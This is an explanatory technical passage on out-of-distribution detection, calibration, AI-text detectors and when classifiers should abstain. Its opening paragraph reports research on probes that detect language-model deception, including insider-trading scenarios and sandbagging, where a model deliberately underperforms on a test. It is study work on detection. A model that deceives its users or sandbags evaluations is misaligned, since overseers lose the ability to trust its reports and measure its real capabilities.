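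Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined why deception probes fail on new material. A probe they trained on Llama-3.1-8B's responses in role-play scenarios had an AUROC of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading scenarios and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Probes trained on these new datasets reached between 0.869 and 0.950.

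The activations therefore contained enough information to detect deception in the new collections, but the role-play probe relied on patterns that didn't carry over. In the earlier example, by contrast, the network's features for cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe 100 patterns in the role-play activations and pick those likely to apply elsewhere. Restricting the probe to 19 of these patterns raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading collection, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

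None of these AUROCs shows how many honest responses a probe would flag in use, which depends on its threshold.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Text from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was almost certainly written by humans, so researchers can use it to measure how often AI-text detectors wrongly flag human writing. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average false-alarm rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector.

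False-alarm rates can also be very high in a language that a detector wasn't trained on. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, ran five public detectors trained on English on 1,530 Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detectors flagged 0.0%, 11.8%, 25.5%, 59.3% and 81.4% of the passages as machine-written. The detector with no false alarms also caught none of the machine-written text. The one that flagged 81.4% tended to give human text higher AI scores than machine text, with an AUROC of 0.292.

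Even a false-alarm rate of 25.5% would make a detector useless in most schools. Ozaman calculates that if 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93% of that detector's flags would be against honest writers. Flaws in the human passages don't explain the false alarms. Some passages were truncated or read like translations, but the detector with the highest false-alarm rate flagged 28 of the 33 that Ozaman checked and found sound.

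Training on Kazakh text helped but did not eliminate false positives. An mDeBERTa detector trained on Kazakh passages separated human from machine text with an AUROC of 0.998. At its default threshold, it still flagged 7.6% of unseen human passages, and 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words. In the collection, 18.5% of the machine passages but only 0.5% of the human ones had fewer than 120 words, so the detector had probably learned to treat short texts as machine-written. It ranked new texts well, but its default threshold was poorly placed. Setting the threshold on other human passages reduced the rate on the 50-word excerpts to 1.0%.

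Setting a threshold on human writing helps only if that writing resembles what the detector will receive. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) reports that a threshold intended to flag 5% of human texts in English flagged 11.82% of human texts in Spanish. A small sample also makes the threshold less precise. Ozaman had 391 human passages for setting thresholds, and estimates that a threshold meant to flag 1% of human passages could flag from 0.4% to 2.6%.

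Detectors can disagree completely about the same human texts. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The false-alarm rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. They also tested versions of the manuscripts that native speakers had edited. Editing lowered the rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. People had written and edited every manuscript, so the changes must reflect style and not AI authorship. (One of the authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

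Leading commercial detectors give confident false answers much less often on ordinary English. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants to an American master's programme had submitted before ChatGPT. GPTZero flagged at least one essay with high confidence for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram for 0.3%. The rates per essay were lower still, because each applicant submitted several. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants. GPTZero gave them free access to its detector.

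*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither GPTZero nor Pangram flagged any of 200 human-written texts, including research abstracts, news articles and Reddit posts. With only 200 texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. These results don't conflict with the Kazakh ones, since Ozaman tested other detectors and neither GPTZero nor Pangram lists Kazakh as a supported language.

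### Why one detector can have many rates

Suppose a detector of harmful messages receives 1,000 messages unrelated to its training, none of which are harmful.

| Probability of harm | Messages |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 20 |
| From 0.5 up to 0.9 | 40 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.5 | 140 |
| 0.1 or less | 800 |

The false-alarm rate is 6% if the operator flags messages with a probability of harm of at least 0.5, and 2% if the threshold is 0.9. But if a tester counts every answer with at least 0.9 confidence as an error, the rate is 82%, because that count includes the 800 confident "not harmful" answers, which are correct.

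The mix of outside data can change the rate just as much. The selected Gemini probe flagged between 0.7% and 11.5% of harmless prompts, depending on which of four collections they came from. Combining the collections in equal parts would give a rate of about 5%, while using mostly ordinary coding prompts would give about 1%.

The correct answer is sometimes open to dispute. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of a set of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a language model lightly edited those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. These flags are false alarms if the detector is supposed to find text that AI wrote from scratch, but correct if it is supposed to find any use of AI. The same question applies to GPTZero's false-alarm rate per essay, which rose about tenfold when Isley and colleagues accepted lower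 confidence and also counted essays that GPTZero labelled a mix of human and AI writing.

Comparisons are therefore most reliable within a single study, such as between Wang and colleagues' probes on Dolly or between Park and colleagues' detectors on the same manuscripts. Across studies, the results for GPTZero and Pangram on unedited human English are the closest to comparable, although Isley and colleagues' main figures count applicants and the others count texts. Li and colleagues' 66.5% is an FPR@95, so it can't be compared with these false-alarm rates.

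## Can recalibration or extra training correct the confidence?

When a classifier is overconfident on unrelated inputs, developers can recalibrate it or change its training to make it less confident. Recalibration leaves the classifier unchanged and applies a correction to its scores. It takes far less compute than changing the training, but it depends on future inputs resembling the data used to fit the correction.

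### Temperature scaling

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 lowers confidence. With logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the confidence is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. The label doesn't change, because the largest logit is still the largest after the division. Guo and colleagues found this method the simplest and most effective in a broad 2017 comparison of recalibration methods.

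Developers choose T on a validation set, which consists of labelled in-task examples kept out of training. They pick the value that minimises the cross-entropy,

−Σ log p(correct label of x; T), summed over the validation examples x.

That sum includes no unrelated inputs. Suppose two harm detectors give identical scores to every support chat, but one gives a soup recipe a logit of 3 and the other gives it −3. Fitting on support chats gives both the same temperature. If it is 2, the first detector's probability of harm for the recipe is 0.82 and the second's is 0.18. A good fit on the validation set therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector's confidence is right for recipes.

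For some inputs outside the training task, no temperature gives the right confidence. A cat-or-dog classifier is wrong about every aeroplane, so its calibrated confidence on aeroplanes would be 0, but the larger of two softmax probabilities can't be below 0.5. A temperature high enough to bring confident predictions on aeroplanes close to 0.5 would do the same to predictions on cats and dogs with similar logits.

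### One score for two populations

Suppose the harm detector for support chats scores 400 chats at about 0.9, and 360 of them are harmful. The score is well calibrated on support chats. The detector also gives a score of about 0.9 to 200 of 2,000 unrelated messages, none of which are harmful.

| Messages scoring about 0.9 | Number | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chats | 400 | 360 | 90% |
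| Unrelated messages | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole stream | 600 | 360 | 60% |

In the whole stream, a score of 0.9 now means a 60% chance of harm. An operator who labels a sample of the stream could fit a correction that turns 0.9 into 0.6. The new score would be right on average, but too low for the support chats and too high for the unrelated messages. It would also become wrong whenever the mix of the two changed. With twice as many unrelated messages, for example, 360 of 800 would be harmful, or 45% rather than 60%.

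The correction doesn't help the operator separate harmful messages from harmless ones either, because all 600 still have the same score. A threshold below 0.6 flags 240 harmless messages (the 200 unrelated ones and 40 support chats), and a threshold above 0.6 misses the 360 harmful ones.

Most corrections of a single score are monotone, meaning they never rank a message below one that originally scored lower, so they can't repair a wrong order. Suppose another 100 support chats score 0.7, 70 of them are harmful, and no unrelated message has that score. Messages at 0.7 are now more likely to be harmful than messages at 0.9, but no monotone correction can rank them higher. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function, would give both groups the same score, 430/700 or about 0.61. A strictly increasing correction doesn't change the AUROC or FPR@95, since both depend only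 on order.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input's top logit is 1 above a single rival, with every other label far behind, and another input's top logit is 1.8 above two equal rivals, with every other label far behind. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75 at T = 1, but 0.62 and 0.55 at T = 2. Liang and colleagues use this effect in their detector of outside images. A two-label detector has only one logit difference per input, so temperature scaling can't change the ranking.

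A correction can do more if it uses a measurement besides the logits. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2018) tried a temperature that depends on a novelty score: T(x) = T₀ + T₁ × novelty(x). An unfamiliar input then loses more confidence than a familiar one with the same logits. But they set T₀ and T₁ on familiar validation images, so they had no truly novel inputs from which to learn how much to reduce confidence.

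### Calibration when the inputs change

Recalibration carries over to some unfamiliar inputs. Li and Hoiem tested images that differ from the training data but still have a correct label, such as dogs of a breed absent from training. A calibrated classifier should be wrong in fewer than 1% of the predictions it makes with at least 99% confidence. Li and Hoiem trained a classifier to recognise gender, and its predictions at that confidence were 12 times more likely to be wrong when the person came from an age group it hadn't seen.

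Temperature scaling reduced these overconfident errors, even though the temperature was fitted on familiar images. It probably helped partly because deep networks are often overconfident on familiar images too, so lowering confidence overall helps on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Of the methods that are fast to run, it was the best. Averaging ten separately trained and calibrated networks worked better but took ten times as much computation. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) also found such ensembles the most effective on skewed and out-of-domain inputs. Li and Hoiem left out images to which no label applies, such as a pizza shown to a cat-or-dog classifier.

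A correction can also make calibration worse. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrated the confidence of nine language models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Each model's original confidence was the average probability it gave to the tokens of its response. To fit the correction without an answer key, they sampled two responses to each question and recorded whether the final answers agreed. They then used isotonic regression to predict the rate of agreement from the original confidence, and measured the ECE of these predictions against actual correctness.

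| Data used to fit the correction | ECE without correction | ECE with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.197 | 0.069 |
| Same mathematics dataset, other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 |
| Another general-knowledge or science dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 |
| Another mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 |

The correction worked very well on matching data and still helped after two of the three changes. But when Zollo and colleagues transferred it from one mathematics dataset to another, it was worse than no correction. They suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. A confidence score learned from the model's internal activations did better on the same transfer, but its ECE of 0.095 was barely lower than the uncorrected 0.101. All of these changes are mild compared with unrelated content, since every question still had a correct answer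 that the model might give.

On matching data, the correction cut the ECE by about two-thirds but, as expected of a monotone correction, left the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones almost unchanged (0.655 before, 0.647 after). Zollo and colleagues also found that the calibration error of uncorrected token probabilities grew as the models' accuracy fell. On an easy dataset, a model that is always confident looks calibrated because it is nearly always right, so a low ECE there is little evidence of good calibration on harder questions.

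A score can be well calibrated and still rank answers badly. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, asked eleven language models to classify texts into 3 to 151 categories without any training on the task. They compared confidence computed from token probabilities with confidence the models expressed in words, on a five-step scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". Averaged over nine of the models, the ratings in words were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.150 against 0.223 for a typical score based on token probabilities. But they were worse at separating correct labels from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.636 against 0.763.

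For a developer with labelled in-task data, token probabilities are a better starting point than ratings in words, because recalibration can lower the ECE of the probabilities but can't improve how well the ratings rank answers. Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to help but didn't test it. One model, Qwen 3.5 9B, had both good calibration (ECE 0.053) and good ranking (AUROC 0.793) without any correction.

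### Training on outside examples

Since recalibration can't separate in-task and outside inputs that have the same score, the alternative is to change the scores themselves. Outlier exposure adds a collection of outside examples to the training data and rewards the classifier for being unsure about them. The loss has two parts:

L = average of CE(f(x), y) over in-task examples + λ × average of CE(f(x′), u) over outside examples.

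CE is cross-entropy, y is the correct label, λ sets the weight of the second average, and u is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K labels a probability of 1/K. If a cat-or-dog classifier gives an aeroplane probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the aeroplane's term in the second average is 1.52. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the term is 0.69, the minimum. Training therefore pushes both probabilities towards 0.5.

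Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a small network that recognises ten kinds of animals and vehicles, using one large image collection as the outside examples. It improved detection of most of the other outside collections they tried, such as textures, scenery and house numbers, but not handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the natural photographs used as outside examples.

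Outlier exposure made the classifier worse at recognising images that it should have recognised. Li and colleagues tested it on familiar classes from other image collections and on images with 15 kinds of distortion, such as blur, fog and heavy compression. Accuracy fell by more than 10% across these tests, and it also fell on ordinary test images. They attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs. The experiment used one network and one collection of outside examples, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere. The conflict between being uncertain about unfamiliar images and recognising altered familiar ones is likely to be more general, because a developer usually wants a foggy picture of a dog to count as a dog.

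A uniform target is also wrong for many yes-or-no detectors. It would teach a harm detector to give a soup recipe a 0.5 probability of being harmful, when the correct answer is "not harmful". If the outside messages are harmless, developers can label them as such and add them to the training data. Kramár and colleagues did this for most of their Gemini probes, which rarely flagged ordinary coding prompts. If some outside messages do have the attribute being detected, someone has to label them individually.

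Hein and colleagues' version of the idea starts from random noise and doesn't need a collection of real outside images. For each noise image z, the training procedure searches among all images within a small distance ε for the one that gives the network the highest confidence, then penalises that confidence. The added term is

λ × average over z of [ the maximum of log confidence(v) over all images v within ε of z ].

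Searching for the worst case lowers confidence throughout the neighbourhood of each noise image, not just at the image itself. The ReLU theorem still applies, because it holds for almost any weights that training could produce. Noise is also very different from the photographs or messages that a deployed classifier receives.

### An extra class for "anything else"

A developer can add a label for outside examples and train the classifier to use it, instead of spreading probability over the existing labels. A classifier with the labels "cat", "dog" and "anything else" has a correct label for an aeroplane. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to fix the mismatch between what classifiers learn and what detection requires.

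In their test, how well the extra class worked depended on the examples used to train it. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else", and then showed it the other 96 classes in the same image collection. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network had learned to tell cups and skyscrapers from keyboards and porcupines, which it could do without learning what sets keyboards and porcupines apart from everything else.

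A developer with hundreds of kinds of outside object, instead of just two, would cover more cases. But Li and colleagues point out that the examples must represent what will turn up in use, and that this is often unrealistic. In autonomous driving, for instance, unexpected objects will certainly appear, but they will be different each time.

### Ensembles and larger models

Ensembles and Bayesian methods try to lower confidence without outside examples. They consider many sets of weights that fit the training data and measure how far the resulting predictions disagree. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

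entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

Suppose one network gives an aeroplane a 0.95 probability of being a cat and another gives it 0.05. Their average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.20, so the other 0.49 comes from disagreement. But if both networks learned to rely on the same feature and both give 0.95, the disagreement is zero and the average is as confident as either network alone.

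More in-task data tends to make such agreement more likely, which is why detection got worse in Li and colleagues' three-class test as the training set grew. That test used a Bayesian approximation for the final linear layer only. It is weaker evidence against full ensembles, because their members can learn different features. Li and colleagues discuss ensembles but didn't test them. Li and Hoiem report gains, but for inputs that have a correct label. Pearce and colleagues found that AUROC for detecting inputs outside the training task usually improved by a modest 0.01 to 0.05.

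Larger models and broader pretraining help more, but about half of the outside images still passed as in-task with the largest network Li and colleagues tested. On the hardest outside collection, that network's features for in-task and outside images overlapped so much that even a linear classifier trained on examples of both had an AUROC below 95%. No detector available in practice scored close to that.

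Pretraining helps partly because the network has already seen the outsiders. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that confidence generally separated outsiders better in networks that were more accurate on ImageNet. Among networks with an accuracy of about 75% or more, the choice of pretraining data mattered more. Detection improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that also supplied the outsiders, although these networks were hardly more accurate. Their advantage was similar to that of a classifier with an extra class trained on the right examples.

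### A language model with an out-of-scope option

A language model has seen text on many subjects, so a developer may be able to describe "none of these" in words instead of supplying outside examples. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, tested this on CLINC150, Larson and colleagues' collection of requests to a text assistant. One language model read samples of the requests and wrote a list of categories with descriptions. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then saw the descriptions but no example requests, and assigned each request to a category or to "Out of scope", which was for texts "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit".

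GPT-5-mini correctly identified 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejected 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones (2.1%). This is far better than the keyboard-and-porcupine classifier's failure would suggest, especially since many of the out-of-scope requests are close to an in-scope category.

The wording of the categories explains many of the errors. The model wrongly put a question about a credit card's cashback rate in the category for checking a rewards balance. It also rejected an in-scope request to unfreeze a bank account because the category description covered only questions about why an account was blocked. A better description would probably fix that error. Some apparent errors were mistakes in the dataset, which labels a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope even though weather is one of its 150 categories.

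The result also varied greatly from run to run. In another run, the system put 711 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests into ordinary categories. The model that wrote the list had created categories such as general knowledge and household advice for groups of similar requests among them. Those requests fit the new categories, so the main problem was that the list no longer matched the intended scope. A developer who writes a fixed list by hand avoids this failure, but Löwe and Silcock didn't test a fixed list with the original 150 categories. The dataset has also been public since 2019, so the language models may have been trained on it.

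How likely a rejection is to be correct depends on the share of requests that are out of scope. In the test, 18% of requests were out of scope, and 891 of the 987 rejections (90%) were correct. If only 1% of 10,000 requests were out of scope, the same error rates would give about 89 correct rejections and 211 wrong ones, so only 30% would be correct.

### What the learnability theorems rule out

None of these remedies works for every kind of input from outside the task, and learning theory explains why. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that sees only in-task examples and must then recognise inputs from outside the task. The paper defines detection as learnable if some algorithm approaches the best possible result at a guaranteed rate as the number of examples grows, for every combination of in-task and outside data under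 consideration.

If any combination of in-task and outside distributions is allowed, detection isn't learnable. The main obstacle is overlap. For example, "thanks, bye" can appear both in support chats and in unrelated conversations. Accepting it is better if outside messages are rare, but not if they are very common. The learner can't tell from in-task examples how common outside messages are or how often they say "thanks, bye". Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, so choosing a better threshold can't solve the problem.

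Detection can remain impossible even if no input occurs in both groups. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives an example in which the correct rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and all the outsiders equal that number. A finite sample of in-task numbers leaves infinitely many candidates for the missing number, so no method can identify it from the sample. For any learning method, there are cases without overlap in which the expected error is at least π(1 − π), where π is the share of outsiders. With 20% outsiders, the bound is 16%, hardly better than the 20% error from accepting everything.

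For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, and a rule that accepts only images it has already seen would succeed once it had seen nearly every in-task image. This is of little practical use, because the number of possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits.

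Garov and Chaudhuri recover several positive results by adding assumptions about the data. They also relax the definition of learning, so that the number of examples needed may depend on the in-task data and doesn't have to be known in advance. In the table, a "convex" region has no holes or dents.

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable under the relaxed definition? | Learnable with a number of examples fixed in advance? |
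|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Outsiders lie more than a known distance away | Yes | Yes, if the in-task region has a known maximum size |
| In-task or outside data vary smoothly, within a known limit | Yes | Yes, if the in-task region has a known maximum size |
| The in-task region is convex | No, with two or more dimensions | No, with two or more dimensions |
| The in-task region is convex and the data have a density | Yes | No, with two or more dimensions |

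The simplest method is to accept an input if it lies within the known distance of a training example and reject it otherwise. Suppose the in-task inputs are numbers from 0 to 10 and every outsider is more than 1 away from that range. Training examples at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are then enough to accept everything from 0 to 10. The method never accepts an outsider. Its only errors are rejections of in-task inputs far from any example, which become rarer as examples accumulate. However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. Covering a region of the same width in ten dimensions takes at least 5¹⁰ examples, or almost 10 million.

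These theorems don't rule out good detection in a particular setting. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms. The theorems assume that the learner has no information about the outsiders, but outlier exposure, an extra class and broad pretraining all provide some. That information can help them succeed where in-task training alone fails, but it also makes their success depend on which outsiders appear.

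Whether a gap separates in-task inputs from outsiders also depends on how the network represents them. In the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, so the distance rule could hardly have told dogs from cats. A network with broader training may separate the two, but in-task examples alone can't show whether the features of future outsiders will be far from those of in-task inputs.

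## When should a classifier abstain?

No training method removes every confident mistake, so a classifier also needs a rule for when to abstain. The rule balances the harm of a wrong answer against the drawbacks of abstaining, such as taking up a reviewer's time.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs 0.1. If p is the probability that the classifier's label is correct, the expected cost of answering is

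p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p.

If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a correct answer has none, and abstaining has a penalty of 0.1, then answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The classifier should therefore answer only if p is above 0.9. In general, if abstaining has a penalty of c, the threshold is 1 − c. This is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published an analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

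When some errors are worse than others, the classifier should choose the label with the lowest expected loss, unless abstaining has a lower loss. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) gives this rule. Suppose a classifier screens messages for harm, and the loss is 10 for missing a harmful message, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a human review. If q is the probability that a message is harmful, the expected loss is 10q for letting it through and 1 − q for flagging it. The classifier should let the message through if q is below 0.05, flag it if q is above 0.5, and send it to a reviewer in between. A message that is 90% likely to be harmless would therefore still need a review.

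The derivation holds for any input if p is the true probability that the label is correct for that input. In practice, an operator has to use the classifier's confidence in place of p, and this fails on inputs outside the task. If a cat-or-dog classifier labels an aeroplane "cat" with confidence 0.95, it should answer under the rule. But p is 0, so answering gives an expected loss of 1, ten times the loss from abstaining. Recalibrating on a mixed stream doesn't fix the rule, because the corrected confidence is right only on average.

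### Risk and coverage

Operators often can't quantify how bad an error is, but they can choose an acceptable error rate and find out how many inputs the classifier can answer at that rate. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. In the invented example below, a cat-or-dog classifier receives 100 photographs of cats and dogs, and then the same photographs mixed with 50 of aeroplanes.

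| Confidence threshold | Cats and dogs answered (coverage) | Wrong | Selective risk | Selective risk with aeroplanes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 (100%) | 12 | 12.0% | 62 of 150 (41.3%) |
| 0.80 | 80 (80%) | 4 | 5.0% | 49 of 125 (39.2%) |
| 0.90 | 60 (60%) | 1 | 1.7% | 36 of 95 (37.9%) |
| 0.95 | 40 (40%) | 0 | 0.0% | 25 of 65 (38.5%) |

On cats and dogs, a higher threshold increases accuracy but reduces coverage. With the aeroplanes added, the selective risk stays near 40% at every threshold, because half of the aeroplanes have a confidence of at least 0.95. Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

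### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

An error rate measured on a sample can be low by luck, especially if someone tries many thresholds and keeps the best one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method that allows for both problems. It takes a trained classifier and a fresh labelled sample, ranks the sample by confidence, and searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. For each candidate, it counts the m inputs that the classifier would answer and the e errors among them. It then solves this equation for b, an upper bound on the true error rate:

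Σ (for j from 0 to e) C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ / k.

The left side is the chance of seeing at most e errors in m answers if the true error rate is b. The right side divides δ, the chance of failure that the operator accepts, by k, the number of candidate thresholds in the search. This division keeps the chance that any of the bounds fails below δ. For example, with no errors in 300 answers and δ / k = 0.05, b is about 1%. If b is below the target error rate, the search tries a lower threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise, it tries a higher one.

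Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles that was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it answered all of them. They used about 5,000 labelled images to choose thresholds and set δ to 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and was wrong on 4.86%. The bound is valid for any confidence score, because the method uses the score only to rank inputs. A score that ranks them badly leads to low coverage or a missed target.

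The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. Suppose the classifier with the 1% target receives 10,000 ordinary images and 1,000 outside images, and 300 of the outside images pass the threshold. It answers 7,856 ordinary images with about 72 errors, and the 300 outside images raise the error rate among its answers to 4.6%. An operator could add outside images to the labelled sample and count every answer to them as an error, but the bound would then hold only for that mix of images.

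Conformal methods give similar guarantees under a slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that conformal prediction produces a set of labels at a confidence level the user chooses. At 95%, at least 95% of the sets contain the correct label on average. A cat-or-dog classifier could answer when its set has exactly one label and abstain otherwise.

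However, that guarantee covers all the sets, not only those that lead to an answer. If 60 of 100 sets contain both labels and 5 of the other 40 contain only the wrong one, 95% of the sets include the correct label but 12.5% of the answers are wrong. Conformal abstention instead limits the error rate among the answers. This is harder because selecting which inputs to answer can break exchangeability, as *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out, and because the error rate can rise with the threshold, as in the last row of the table above. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to cases where the error rate rises this way. None of these methods gives a guarantee for aeroplanes after calibration on cats and dogs alone.

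### Ambiguous inputs and outside inputs

A perfect detector of outside images would reject all 50 aeroplanes in the earlier example, but the classifier would still mislabel 12 of the 100 cats and dogs. Liang, Peng and Sun conclude that detecting outside images is only a weak form of selective classification. Real detectors also reject some unusual inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

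Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make a similar argument about how researchers test detectors. Suppose a classifier of apes and bears receives a photograph of a kind of ape that was absent from its training data. People can disagree about whether the photograph is an outlier, but the label "ape" is clearly correct. The researchers compared confidence scores by how well they caught wrong labels across a wide range of altered images and new classes, and plain softmax confidence did best overall. Ranking first among the available methods doesn't mean that it catches most errors on inputs from outside the training task.

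Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best possible rule for a classifier that faces both problems. They assign a cost c_in to abstaining on an in-task input, c_out to answering an outside input, and 1 − c_in − c_out to a wrong answer on an in-task input. P_in(x) and P_out(x) are the probabilities (or densities) of input x among in-task and outside inputs. For a given x, answering contributes

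(1 − c_in − c_out) × P_in(x) × (1 − maxᵧ P_in(y | x)) + c_out × P_out(x)

to the total cost, and abstaining contributes c_in × P_in(x). Dividing both by P_in(x) gives the rule. The classifier should abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − maxᵧ P_in(y | x)) + c_out × P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in.

The expression 1 − maxᵧ P_in(y | x) is the chance that the best label is wrong if the input belongs to the task. It is large for a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. The ratio P_out(x) / P_in(x) shows how much more typical the input is of outsiders than of in-task inputs, and it is large for an aeroplane. With c_in and c_out both set to 0.1, the rule gives these results for four invented images:

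| Image | Confidence | P_out / P_in | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.008 + 0.001 = 0.009 | Answer |
| Blurred animal | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.320 + 0.001 = 0.321 | Abstain |
| Aeroplane | 0.99 | 50 | 0.008 + 5 = 5.008 | Abstain |
| Unusual cat | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.080 + 0.050 = 0.130 | Abstain |

For the unusual cat, neither term exceeds 0.1 alone, but their sum does. The rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold that changes with the input. At these costs, the threshold is 0.875 when the ratio is 0 and about 0.94 when it is 0.5. Once the ratio reaches 1, the classifier abstains at any confidence below 1. If c_out is 0, the ratio has no effect and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. The rule depends only on the ratio if c_in and c_out add up to 1.

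Softmax confidence can serve as an estimate of maxᵧ P_in(y | x), but the ratio is much harder to estimate. With in-task data alone, Narasimhan and colleagues substitute an existing novelty score. They also tried training an extra output to distinguish in-task inputs from an unlabelled "wild" sample, such as logged traffic, which mixes in-task and outside inputs. This output estimates P_mix(x) / P_in(x), where P_mix describes the wild sample. If a share π of that sample is in-task, then

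P_out(x) / P_in(x) = (P_mix(x) / P_in(x) − π) / (1 − π).

We can find π from inputs that are certain not to be outsiders, because P_out is 0 for them and P_mix / P_in therefore equals π. If π is 0.9 and an input's measured ratio is 5.9, its corrected ratio is 50. To set the penalties, an operator chooses how much to penalise answers to outside inputs and what share of inputs the classifier may reject, then adjusts the one remaining parameter until the classifier rejects that share.

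The rule works only as well as its estimate of the ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on equal numbers of in-task and outside images, without using any outside images in training. The figures below are areas under the risk-coverage curve, where answering an outside image counts three times as much as misclassifying an in-task one.

| Outside images | Confidence alone | Combined rule |
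|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.145 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.234 | 0.170 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.191 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.252 |
| Classes outside ImageNet's labels (ImageNet-O) | 0.325 | 0.378 |

With a novelty score called the residual, the combined rule beat confidence on five of the eight outside collections and lost on three. With a novelty score based on the size of the network's features, it did worse than confidence on all eight. Wild data helped when it contained the same kind of outsiders as the test. For a classifier of 100 everyday categories tested with house numbers as the outsiders, the area fell from 0.307 with confidence alone to 0.221 when the wild sample included house numbers. It was 0.315 when the wild sample's outsiders came from a general photo collection, even though that sample contained far more outsiders.

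### Comparing inputs with past successes and mistakes

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, don't treat ambiguous and outside inputs separately. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. It implies that the best score for selecting answers is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c describes the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and p_w those that it labels wrongly. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones. An aeroplane and a misread cat both belong to p_w, so the rule doesn't need to know why an answer is wrong.

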